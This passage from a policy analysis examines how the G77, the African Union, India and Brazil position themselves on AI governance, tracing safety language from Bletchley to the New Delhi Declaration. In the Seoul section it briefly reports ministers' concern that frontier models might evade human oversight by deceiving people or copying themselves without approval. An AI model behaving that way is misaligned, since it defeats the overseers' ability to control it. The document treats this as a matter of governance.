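The first two are close to what the G77 had asked for, including its point that access without the ability to shape the technology is not enough. The third addresses a subject that the group's statement had left out. None of the four deals with testing frontier models, although safe and trustworthy AI had its own plenary session. Guterres had put safety first and capacity third among his four priorities when he opened the meeting. The United Nations transcript, *Setting the Scene*, records his call for "common baselines for frontier systems".

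Developing countries are not solely responsible for that gap. A point on frontier testing would have needed American acceptance to count as convergence, and Tanner and colleagues report that the White House adviser sent by the United States spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The list is also the co-chairs' own interpretation of the discussion, which governments did not negotiate. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, quotes the co-chairs' observation that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Children's safety may be the most likely subject for early agreement. The Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles it out from the recurring themes, and countries would not have to choose between development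 and safety to support it.

### The General Debate of September 2026

Each session of the General Assembly opens with the General Debate, a round of speeches by national leaders. In September 2026, they raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The earlier debate took place two months before the release of ChatGPT, so a large rise is unsurprising. The count also doesn't distinguish passing mentions from detailed proposals.

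*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), a collection of extracts for the website Tech Policy Press, puts Nigeria and Argentina among the governments most wary of regulation. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's speech. He added that people could use AI to wage war as well as to improve health care and farming. Nigeria's government objects to fear as the starting point, but it does not object to every limit on AI, since it had sponsored the 2023 draft protocol on autonomous weapons.

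Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to regulation itself, arguing that government control of innovation gives some people the power to limit what others create. He promised "to not regulate preemptively" and to offer AI companies limited liability and tax incentives. This free-market argument would count against many G77 requests as well as against safety rules. Argentina belongs to the G77, but in June it had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. El Salvador, another G77 member, joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue.

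Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, president of Türkiye, which is not a G77 member, called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. A convention is the most binding instrument any speaker in this group proposed, though his call leaves open whether it would restrain developers, guarantee access or do both. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her condition concerns who writes the rules, so a strict licensing treaty could meet it as easily as a weak declaration.

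Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both warned that the digital divide must not turn into an AI divide. Guterres had used nearly the same words in Geneva, and phrases spread between UN speeches, so the two warnings are not independent evidence. The two countries' requests differed more. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a capacity-building fund and connected AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. South Africa also mentioned Africa's minerals and wanted more of the processing done there.

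These differences offer some support for the interest-based explanation. Countries with minerals talked about minerals, a small island state talked about equal participation, and a government close to Washington talked about free enterprise. Several of them began with the shared story about the divide, but that story did not determine what they asked for next or how they viewed regulation.

Finland and Norway had launched a call on frontier risk that was available to leaders that week. Supported by 22 leaders, it proposed testing before release, independent evaluation and a possible international institution. None of the General Debate extracts from developing countries mentions it. Pakistan addressed slowing frontier AI, but at a Security Council briefing on the subject. The omission does not amount to opposition, because most leaders had only a few minutes for AI in a speech that also had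 to cover wars, debt and climate, and many were speaking partly to voters at home.

Ten extracts are too few to show how common each position is, and Jahangir and Hendrix chose them to illustrate the range. A content analysis would code all 128 statements by what each government requested, accepted and opposed. The closest equivalent for 2025 is Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, a digest that people and AI tools compiled. It sorts remarks by theme and country but does not count them. Egypt wanted better access for developing countries that year, and Mozambique wanted Africa to help define international standards, so neither demand was new in 2026.

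The digest also shows why counting positions would be difficult. It lists the Philippines under "AI for development and growth", although the Philippines said that AI carries profound risks and needs safeguards so that digital societies narrow divides instead of widening them. It lists Malawi under responsible AI, although Malawi wanted a global framework partly to make AI "a force for development". Both governments treated safeguards as a condition of development, so a tally that separated support for development from support for safeguards would misclassify them.

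## What the summit declarations show, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Because signing a summit declaration is optional, the host can soften the wording until enough governments agree to sign. A signature shows what a government was willing to accept in public, but a missing one may mean either that the government objected or just that its delegation had no instructions. Even so, the texts from the four summits show fairly exactly when severe risk dropped out of the declarations, and which governments had signed declarations that included it before then.

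The table includes a statement by ministers in Seoul, because many more developing countries signed it than signed the leaders' declaration there.

| Text | Signatories | Severe risk | Access | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Welcome for policies that help developing countries build capacity | None binding; a promise to keep cooperating |
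| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; Singapore is the only G77 member | A "particular responsibility" for frontier developers, with no danger named | Bridging AI divides between and within countries | None binding; support for safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | Joint research and training with developing countries | None binding; a plan to define risk thresholds |
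| Paris Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | None named | First on the list of priorities | None binding; a platform for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India and Kenya | None named; "potential security aspects" | Affordable AI resources for all countries | None binding; a set of voluntary initiatives |

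### When severe risk left the texts

Eleven members of the G77 joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), as did China. They agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and that the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology were especially worrying. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on whoever builds such models. In one paragraph, they welcomed policies to help developing countries with capacity-building. Neither that paragraph nor those on safety included funding.

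Most of the developing countries that helped to describe the danger at Bletchley had no part in the plan to test for it. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a separate statement from the same summit, came from the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Singapore was the only G77 member among them. Six months later in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration and announced that they wanted an international network for AI safety science.

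Ministers in Seoul then produced the strongest wording of the series. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their statement. The signatories, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, recognised that a frontier model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without approval. They planned to work out thresholds beyond which the risk would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Brazil and China, which had joined the Bletchley text, did not sign.

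Kenya and Nigeria accepted more of the language of frontier risk in May 2024 than any G7 leader has signed at a summit in this series since, which is evidence against the view that developing countries will not accept it. Accepting it required little of them, though, because the ministers expected governments to promote outside evaluation of models "developed in our jurisdictions", and neither Kenya nor Nigeria had a frontier developer. The ministers also called for testing methods that take account of different cultures and languages, which was a gain for developing countries.

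The Paris statement contained no thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), governments commended the earlier summits and noted the resulting voluntary commitments. The only risk they pledged to keep addressing was to information integrity, and they did not mention weapons or loss of control. Access moved to the top of their priorities, and they stressed the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity.

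In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 15 references to AI safety in the leaders' text from Bletchley, 14 in the one from Seoul, 6 in the one from Paris and none in the one from New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, and this one leaves out the ministers' statement. But more than half of the fall came before the New Delhi summit.

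### From "safety" to "impact"

The United Kingdom called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. The title of the next one, the AI Seoul Summit, left out "safety", and the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme gave the leaders' session the subtitle "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired the session, so it was two rich countries that began to broaden the agenda beyond safety. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and did not present the change as a retreat.

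France called its summit the AI Action Summit and gave it a wider agenda of open models, jobs, energy use and public-interest projects. India co-chaired it (Business Standard, 2025). The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, argued in Paris for a different change. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he credits Vance with trying to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

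India chose the word "impact" for its summit. Singh and colleagues explain that earlier summits had dealt mainly with how to develop and govern frontier models safely, whereas India wanted to discuss how to use existing AI for people whom technology had served badly. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of people attended, and that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, described this as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit.

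The backers of this change in vocabulary had quite different aims. France wanted public investment and cooperation, India wanted wide use of the technology, and the United States wanted less regulation. Kratsios called the succession of summit names "clearly a positive development" but doubted it was much more than cosmetic.

### Did developing countries cause the shift?

The shift away from AI governance began before the New Delhi summit. The United States turned against international rules on AI after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Singh and colleagues note that the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit that February, and that in June the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's AI Act,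 partly to reduce bureaucracy. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that some policymakers at New Delhi saw the summit as a natural progression from Paris, where priorities had begun to move from governance to commerce.

The two governments that refused to sign the Paris statement had nearly opposite reasons. The United States warned that regulation could slow innovation. The United Kingdom complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. At least one rich country was therefore still interested in severe risk, although the United States, which mattered most, had lost interest.

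Developing countries did have some influence. India co-chaired the Paris summit, and five of the nine founders of its public-interest AI platform were Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to the footnotes to the statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). France may have widened the agenda partly to attract such partners. India could have tried to restore the Seoul wording in 2026, when it controlled the draft, but the final text contains none of it.

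On this evidence, developing countries helped the shift along and India completed it, but they did not start it. The February 2026 summit did not test whether India, as host, would accept severe-risk wording, because the American government was no longer asking for it.

### What the New Delhi Declaration contains

The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published has seven pillars, which India called chakras:

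- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
- access for social empowerment
- human capital, meaning skills and training
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, mostly about energy use

The Declaration puts access first. In it, governments recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, so that all countries can develop and use AI for their own citizens. To this end, they "take note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework on access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without endorsing it. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter itself, just over a quarter of the number that backed the Declaration.

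Most of the other pillars also have a voluntary platform or set of principles. The Global AI Impact Commons is a place to find uses of AI that have worked in one country and copy them in another. A Trusted AI Commons collects testing tools and benchmarks, and a network links scientific institutions that use AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text.

The passage on danger is in the third pillar, where governments agreed that "advancing secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most benefit from the technology. They added that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and pointed to industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. The passage does not use the words "safety" or "risk". "Security" usually means protecting a system from attackers, whereas "safety"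 also covers harm that the system does while working as built, or after its operators lose control of it. A government could read the broader meaning into the passage but is not obliged to.

The summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. In the Declaration, the pillar is called "Secure and Trusted AI" and the collection is called the Trusted AI Commons, so neither name mentions safety. The change was evidently deliberate, and American views on the word were well known, but it is not public who asked for it.

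More surprisingly, the New Delhi Declaration also lacks much of the usual vocabulary of development, including "developing countries", "capacity-building" and "digital divide". All three ideas were in the Bletchley text, which critics remember as a rich countries' document about catastrophe. The Declaration omits the Paris signatories' aim of avoiding market concentration, and it does not mention finance, although Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund at the same summit. It offers access to everyone in general terms, without calling on any government to pay for it. It is weak on safety, and it is also weak on development compared with what the G77 requests at the UN.

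### The changing count of endorsers

Reports of the number of endorsers vary because India kept adding names and writers often counted organisations as countries. India expected to publish the Declaration on Friday 20 February but delayed it by a day to collect more signatures. On Saturday, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Many reports combined the two figures and wrote "88 countries".

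Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports the new total of 89 countries and the same two organisations. The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries and the two organisations, which is two countries too many.

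The composition of the list matters more than its length. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*, an assessment by the Cape Town policy institute Research ICT Africa, puts 75% of the signatories in the Global South and 35% in the Global North, but these shares add up to 110%. About half of the countries on the official list are developing countries. Around 40 belong to the G77, less than a third of its members. Twelve African countries endorsed the Declaration, compared with seven in Paris and three at Bletchley. But Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union, which all signed in Paris, are not on the New Delhi list.

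### How the United States could sign

Kratsios told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day his government's name was on the Declaration. The two can be reconciled because Kratsios was objecting to international bodies and central control, and the Declaration creates neither. It refers to respect for national sovereignty and to industry-led measures.

The New Delhi Declaration also omits two UN bodies that Washington disliked, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, to which the Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment. Kratsios complained in New Delhi that the Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a digital policy research group, calls the omission striking. A South Centre brief of May 2026 describes the summit as clearly linked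 to the UN processes. That is fair as an account of the speeches, since Guterres promoted those processes there, but the link is not in the agreed text.

The Declaration also suited American trade policy. Kratsios argued that a focus on "speculative risks" isolates developing countries from the AI economy, and offered them American technology as a route to "real AI sovereignty". The offer included a new World Bank fund, loans from American export agencies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers within the Peace Corps, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Much of this finance would help countries buy American products. A promise of wider access is compatible with both the G77's idea of sovereignty and Kratsios's, although the G77 means having a say in how others shape the technology and its rules, while Kratsios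 meant owning and running systems bought from American companies, with sensitive data kept at home.

Washington had thus taken up part of the development-first argument and was using it against risk rules. India accepted some of the same reasoning. On the day of Kratsios's speech, the two governments signed a declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports. India also joined Pax Silica during the summit.

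Brookings sees some hope for cooperation in the American signature, since it suggests that the administration will support voluntary arrangements even while it opposes binding ones. That is plausible, but signing required nothing of the United States, so it is weak evidence that the administration would do more.

### Two verdicts on New Delhi

Supporters judge the summit by who shaped it. The South Centre argues that the spread of high-level AI meetings had pushed many developing countries' priorities to the margins, and that India put those priorities at the core of the discussion. Singh and colleagues argue that the summit established wide use and development outcomes as legitimate aims for cooperation on AI, no longer secondary matters to take up after safety. They think this will be hard to reverse. It was also a diplomatic success for India that China, Russia, the United States and every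 other G7 country endorsed the same text, a year after the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign in Paris.

The summit drew on a wider range of countries than Bletchley had, with Ethiopia, Mozambique and Nepal among its signatories, but the claim that the majority of countries were at last heard needs qualifying. More than 100 countries sent delegations, which is a majority of the UN's members, but the 90 that endorsed the Declaration are slightly fewer than half. Some of the developing countries that signed were not happy with what the summit achieved, and Brazil's President Lula also had reservations.

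Critics focus on what the signatories agreed to. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors were discussing child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it appeared in the official outcome. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, saw the American signature as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was milder, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential", and wanted governments to build binding ones on them.

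Not all of these critics want severe risks back at the top. Research ICT Africa calls the commitments thin and observes that no new coalition of middle powers came out of the summit, but it also complains that global safety talks concentrate on frontier risks and neglect hate, discrimination and damage to elections. DFRLab lists bias, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs among the known harms for which the Declaration has no concrete remedy. The Declaration emphasises the benefits of using AI over both catastrophic risks and present harms. If India had dropped catastrophe to make room for present harms, the text would contain more about them. A companion set of voluntary company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, covered usage data and testing in more languages.

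DFRLab points out in the summit's defence that earlier summits did not produce binding standards either. Because the text was not binding, dropping a sentence about catastrophe did not release any laboratory from an obligation, and Brookings reports that the American centre still convenes an international network of safety institutes. The change mainly weakens the starting point for future negotiations. A diplomat who wants thresholds for dangerous models now has to cite the ministers' text of 2024, and others can reply that governments have since moved on. Developing countries gained a larger part in the summits just as the commitments in the declarations became weaker for everyone, so it is hard to know what stronger commitments they would have accepted.

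### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to be inclusive and neutral. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second brings back a word that New Delhi had left out. Neither priority mentions frontier models, though the office says the framework is meant to leave room for developments in the field.

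Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will oversee preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. The "Road to Geneva" events beforehand are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said in July 2026 that developing countries' participation in AI would be one of the questions Switzerland wanted to press, according to the broadcaster La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

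The 2027 Geneva summit falls a month after the second UN Dialogue in New York, so many of the same officials will discuss similar subjects at both. The Swiss hosts will also have to choose whether to include human rights and the UN process in their text, as France did, or leave them out, as India did. The United States endorsed the New Delhi text but not the Paris one. In 2028 the series returns to a G77 member, the United Arab Emirates, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports.

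## Case studies of the African Union, India and Brazil

India, Brazil and twelve African countries all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. But their domestic and regional policies are better evidence of what they want, because a government has to fund a national plan and defend a bill against the companies it would regulate.

The African Union, India and Brazil all start from the G77's view that AI is first a development issue. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) adds that poorer countries risk depending on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. Few officials in the three cases would dispute either point. If this shared narrative determines positions, all three should also want roughly the same things in talks on regulation, the role of the UN and severe risk.

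### What the African Union has adopted

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is the closest thing Africa has to a common AI policy. The Union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra in July 2024. Most of its fifteen areas of action concern the use of AI in farming, health, education and public services, or the electricity, data and skills needed to support it. Reducing risk is one of its five broad aims.

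In the section on safety, the African Union uses the word mostly to mean security. A safe system keeps out unauthorised people, does not leak data, and has operators who notice breaches quickly and contain them. The list of threats, taken from a British government paper written for the Bletchley summit, includes cyberattacks, fraud, images of child abuse, synthetic media that weaken trust in government, and physical danger as generative AI spreads into infrastructure and military systems. The Union added that a system that wrongly predicts a conflict could start one by leading one side to raise its guard and the other to respond in kind.

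The phrase "existential risks" occurs once in the African Union's AI strategy, in a recommendation that the African Union Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on the subject. The Union did not specify what it would argue in those debates, but it did plan to prepare for them, including through African-led research on long-term risks and an annual conference on AI safety and security. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, welcome the strategy but find little in it on technical safety measures, such as tools to detect disinformation.

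The African Union asks foreign partners for money, technical help and data, and for a larger voice in the forums that discuss AI. It complains that most meetings are held in rich countries, which are expensive for African delegates to travel to. But it also wants AI in Africa to "primarily rely" on investment by African governments and companies, so that the continent keeps control of the technology. A government that follows this approach has to be selective about the foreign help it accepts.

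The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali that April, is more ambitious about funding. Its signatories are the African Union, Smart Africa (an alliance that promotes digital policy) and 52 of Africa's 54 UN members, all but the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania. They announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and philanthropic capital and be twenty times the size of the global fund that Guterres later proposed. They also promised "Africa-first" procurement of AI and a network of computing centres under African control.

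The governments in Kigali cited the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as foundations, but hardly used them. They called for safeguards against harm and endorsed an African scientific panel that would study risks as well as opportunities. They did not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control. Segun and colleagues observe that the Kigali text contains less about safety than the Union's strategy of nine months earlier.

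### AI at the Peace and Security Council

The African Union also deals with AI in its Peace and Security Council, which is responsible for preventing and managing conflict. Even this body was enthusiastic about what AI could do for peace, democracy and development when it first met on the subject in June 2024. In March 2025 it asked for a Common African Position and an African charter on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa.

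The tone had changed by the third meeting, on 16 April 2026. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers expressed concern about cybercrime, disinformation, technology-facilitated violence and the "potential weaponization of AI". They wanted rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a standard term in talks on autonomous weapons. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) see the start of a shift towards realism, but think the Council should pay more attention to autonomous drones, job losses, data centres' use of water and power, and government surveillance. Some member states carry out such surveillance, which gives them an obvious reason to avoid the subject.

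The Council responds to danger mostly by calling for development. In the paragraph on misuse, ministers move directly from weaponisation to the need to close gaps in "electricity, computing power, high-quality datasets, infrastructure and technical expertise". This makes sense for some threats, because a country cannot spot deepfakes in its own languages without data and skilled staff, but better electricity does not stop a militia from buying armed drones.

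Ministers also backed industrial policies that support "disclosure of source code to ensure digital catchup". The Council's stated reason was catching up, though regulators could also use such disclosure to inspect products. This position conflicts more directly with the frontier-risk agenda than anything in the 2024 strategy, because many advocates of that agenda want companies to guard their most capable models more closely. However, source code without the trained parameters would reveal only part of a model, and the Council did not single out frontier systems.

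The Union has been slow to turn these texts into institutions. In April 2026 the Council was still asking the Commission to speed up the Common African Position and an African fund for AI. The ministers did not give the size of the fund or connect it to the $60 billion promised in Kigali. The Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has its own white paper on AI, and Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* reports concerns that the white paper does not fit well with the continental strategy.

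The African Union's position serves governments that import nearly all their AI and would bargain poorly on their own. It also suits the Commission, which would gain a coordinating role and perhaps a fund to manage. Hardly any member states would have to give anything up.

### What African governments do on their own

The African Union cannot make its members carry out the strategy, and few had done much on safety before it appeared. Segun and colleagues cite an index covering 41 African countries. Researchers found evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of them, even though work by a university or campaign group was enough to count. The data end in November 2023, so they don't show whether the strategy made a difference.

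Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three categories the researchers used: government frameworks, government actions, and work outside government. It is also the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute of its own when Segun and colleagues wrote. They add that a shortage of computing power makes it hard for African researchers to test frontier models, so a request for more of it can also be a request to take part in safety work.

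South Africa raised critical minerals at the General Assembly in September 2026, while its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argued that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" on AI, Jahangir and Hendrix report. Linking minerals to AI rules is a stronger bargaining position than appealing to fairness, because AI hardware needs minerals that Africa has. However, this is the position of South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The African Union's strategy lists natural resources among Africa's advantages in a single clause, and the Council's communiqué of April 2026 does not mention minerals. African countries without large deposits would gain little from such a bargain, which may explain why the communiqué omits it.

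Other African governments have different emphases. APAnews' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security* reports that Morocco used the Council's April meeting to call for African systems of monitoring, early warning and rapid response against threats such as information manipulation. Five months later, Nigeria refused to give in to "paranoia", which is hard to reconcile with the Council's worries about weaponisation. The phrase "Africa's position" on AI is therefore best reserved for texts that the Union has adopted.

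### India: voluntary rules and its own models

India has a much larger AI programme than any African country. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) put the budget of the IndiaAI Mission at about $1.25 billion over five years and count more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run models. "Safe and Trusted AI" is one of the mission's seven parts, which also include cheap computing for researchers and start-ups, public datasets, Indian foundation models and skills training.

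In November 2025 India's IT ministry published AI governance guidelines that advise against a separate AI law for now. The government relies instead on existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, and on voluntary measures by companies. "Innovation over restraint" is one of the guidelines' seven principles. The ministry also listed loss of control among the risks of AI, so it chose this approach while aware of the debate about frontier AI.

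India's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, works through partner universities and research bodies rather than a central laboratory. Much of the safety research funded by the IndiaAI Mission deals with bias, deepfakes and privacy. These are pressing problems in a country with many languages and frequent elections, and Indian researchers can study them without access to the internals of American models.

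In international forums, India argues for the freedom to develop its own AI. In September 2026 the external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly that each nation has a right "to shape its ecosystem", with its own models and deployment strategies that suit its national goals. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. Jaishankar's principle would be compatible with a duty to test models before release, provided that each country ran its own tests. It would be harder to reconcile with an international licence or a treaty that limited the size of training runs. India has more reason than most developing countries to worry about such limits, because it may one day have a model large enough for them to apply.

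India's record on severe risk has changed with the setting. It signed the statements at Bletchley and Seoul, then hosted a summit whose declaration named no severe risk. At that summit, though, Narendra Modi compared AI to nuclear power and warned that "directionless" AI would lead to destruction, according to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. He then turned to what AI can do for people now. Indian leaders evidently accept that AI could be very dangerous, but they do not conclude that outsiders should restrain it.

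India has an interest in staying close to Washington. It depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and for many of the models its companies use. In February 2026 it joined the Pax Silica partnership and reached an interim trade deal that was to cut American tariffs on its goods from 50% to 18%. In *AI*, an opinion piece for CircleID, the public policy specialist James Görgen cites the State Department's description of a "concierge service" in which American diplomats help partner countries obtain chips. A government that wants to train its own models may value faster access to chips more than any clause in a UN text.

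Critics see a contradiction in India's position. India had spent years asserting control over its data, and a government working paper had called for AI companies to pay royalties when they train on copyrighted Indian material. Mishra (2026) argues in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility as an alternative* that at the New Delhi summit the government concentrated on attracting investment from the technology companies it had criticised. American firms already dominate parts of the digital infrastructure that India recommends to other countries, such as its public payments system, where Google and Walmart lead the market.

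Indian officials would call this "strategic autonomy", or working with whichever partner suits the purpose. Mishra accepts that the policy explains some of the contradictions. But it still limits India's claim to speak for the South. The right Jaishankar invokes belongs to every nation, but the few that Washington has chosen as partners can most easily get the chips needed to use it.

### Brazil: stricter rules at home

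Brazil has also committed about 23 billion reais to its AI plan for 2024 to 2028, which emphasizes public services, inclusion and high-performance computing. It differs from India mainly in how far it wants to regulate AI.

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house the following March. Cai and Guan still described it as a bill in July 2026. The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. It bans a few uses, including autonomous weapons and social scoring by public authorities, and places duties on companies whose systems affect people's rights in areas such as employment and credit. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk".

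The bill defines systemic risk by a model's effects on fundamental rights, even though that last provision resembles frontier regulation. The senators were thinking mainly of discrimination, manipulation and exclusion, and much less of biological weapons or a system that escapes control. The duties to assess and document a model could still help with severe risks, since a company that has to test for one kind of harm is better prepared to test for another.

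In international forums, Brazil argues for wider access to AI. It used its 2024 G20 presidency to link AI to development, and it made AI governance a major topic at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. President Lula said that AI "must not be a privilege for the few" and should not become a tool of manipulation for millionaires (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, Brazil's BRICS presidency).

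Brazil's strict rules at home are fairly compatible with its appeals abroad for access to AI. The country has no frontier laboratory, so the cost of regulating powerful models would fall largely on foreign companies that want to sell to Brazilians. Brazil can seek access to more products and still use regulation to refuse the bad ones. The two aims would conflict if companies withheld their best models from Brazil in response, or if the US government treated the rules as a trade barrier.

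The domestic bill is limited evidence of Brazil's position in negotiations, because strict rules at home do not necessarily imply support for the frontier-risk agenda. Lawmakers wrote the bill to protect people in Brazil, and a government can support such a law while opposing any international body with power over its own research. Brazil signed the Bletchley text in 2023 but not the ministers' stronger statement in Seoul, and no public explanation is available.

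### BRICS and the role of the UN

The BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance in Rio on 6 July 2025. Cardoso (2025) reports in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* that they supported open-source AI and worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge. According to MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025), they wanted global governance "with the United Nations at its core" that reduces the risks for all countries. D’Auria notes that Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are partner countries, not members, also endorsed the statement.

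TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025) quotes the leaders as saying in the main summit declaration that governance "should mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries". This pairing of risk and access is the moderate form of the development-first position, in which safety is a legitimate aim but never the only one. China, which has frontier laboratories, and Ethiopia, which has none, could both accept this wording without giving anything up.

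India agreed to this text, but the New Delhi Declaration it produced in February 2026, the year it chaired BRICS, leaves out the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. Görgen writes that Lula was reluctant to sign because the declaration did not mention multilateralism or the UN, and that Brazil endorsed it only at the last minute. Görgen is a critic of the summit writing in an opinion piece, and Brazil's government has not publicly confirmed his account. The account does fit Brazil's earlier behaviour, since seven months before it had chaired the summit that put the UN at the core.

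This did not stop Brazil and India from signing a joint agreement during the summit, although Mishra points out that Brazil wants clearer obligations for large technology companies while India treats the same companies as essential infrastructure. In September 2026 both countries joined a declaration, not specifically about AI, that supported multilateralism and UN reform. India therefore has no general objection to the UN. It seems to support a UN role when it has little to lose by doing so, and to leave the UN out when that helps bring the United States into an agreement.

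### Does a shared narrative produce shared positions?

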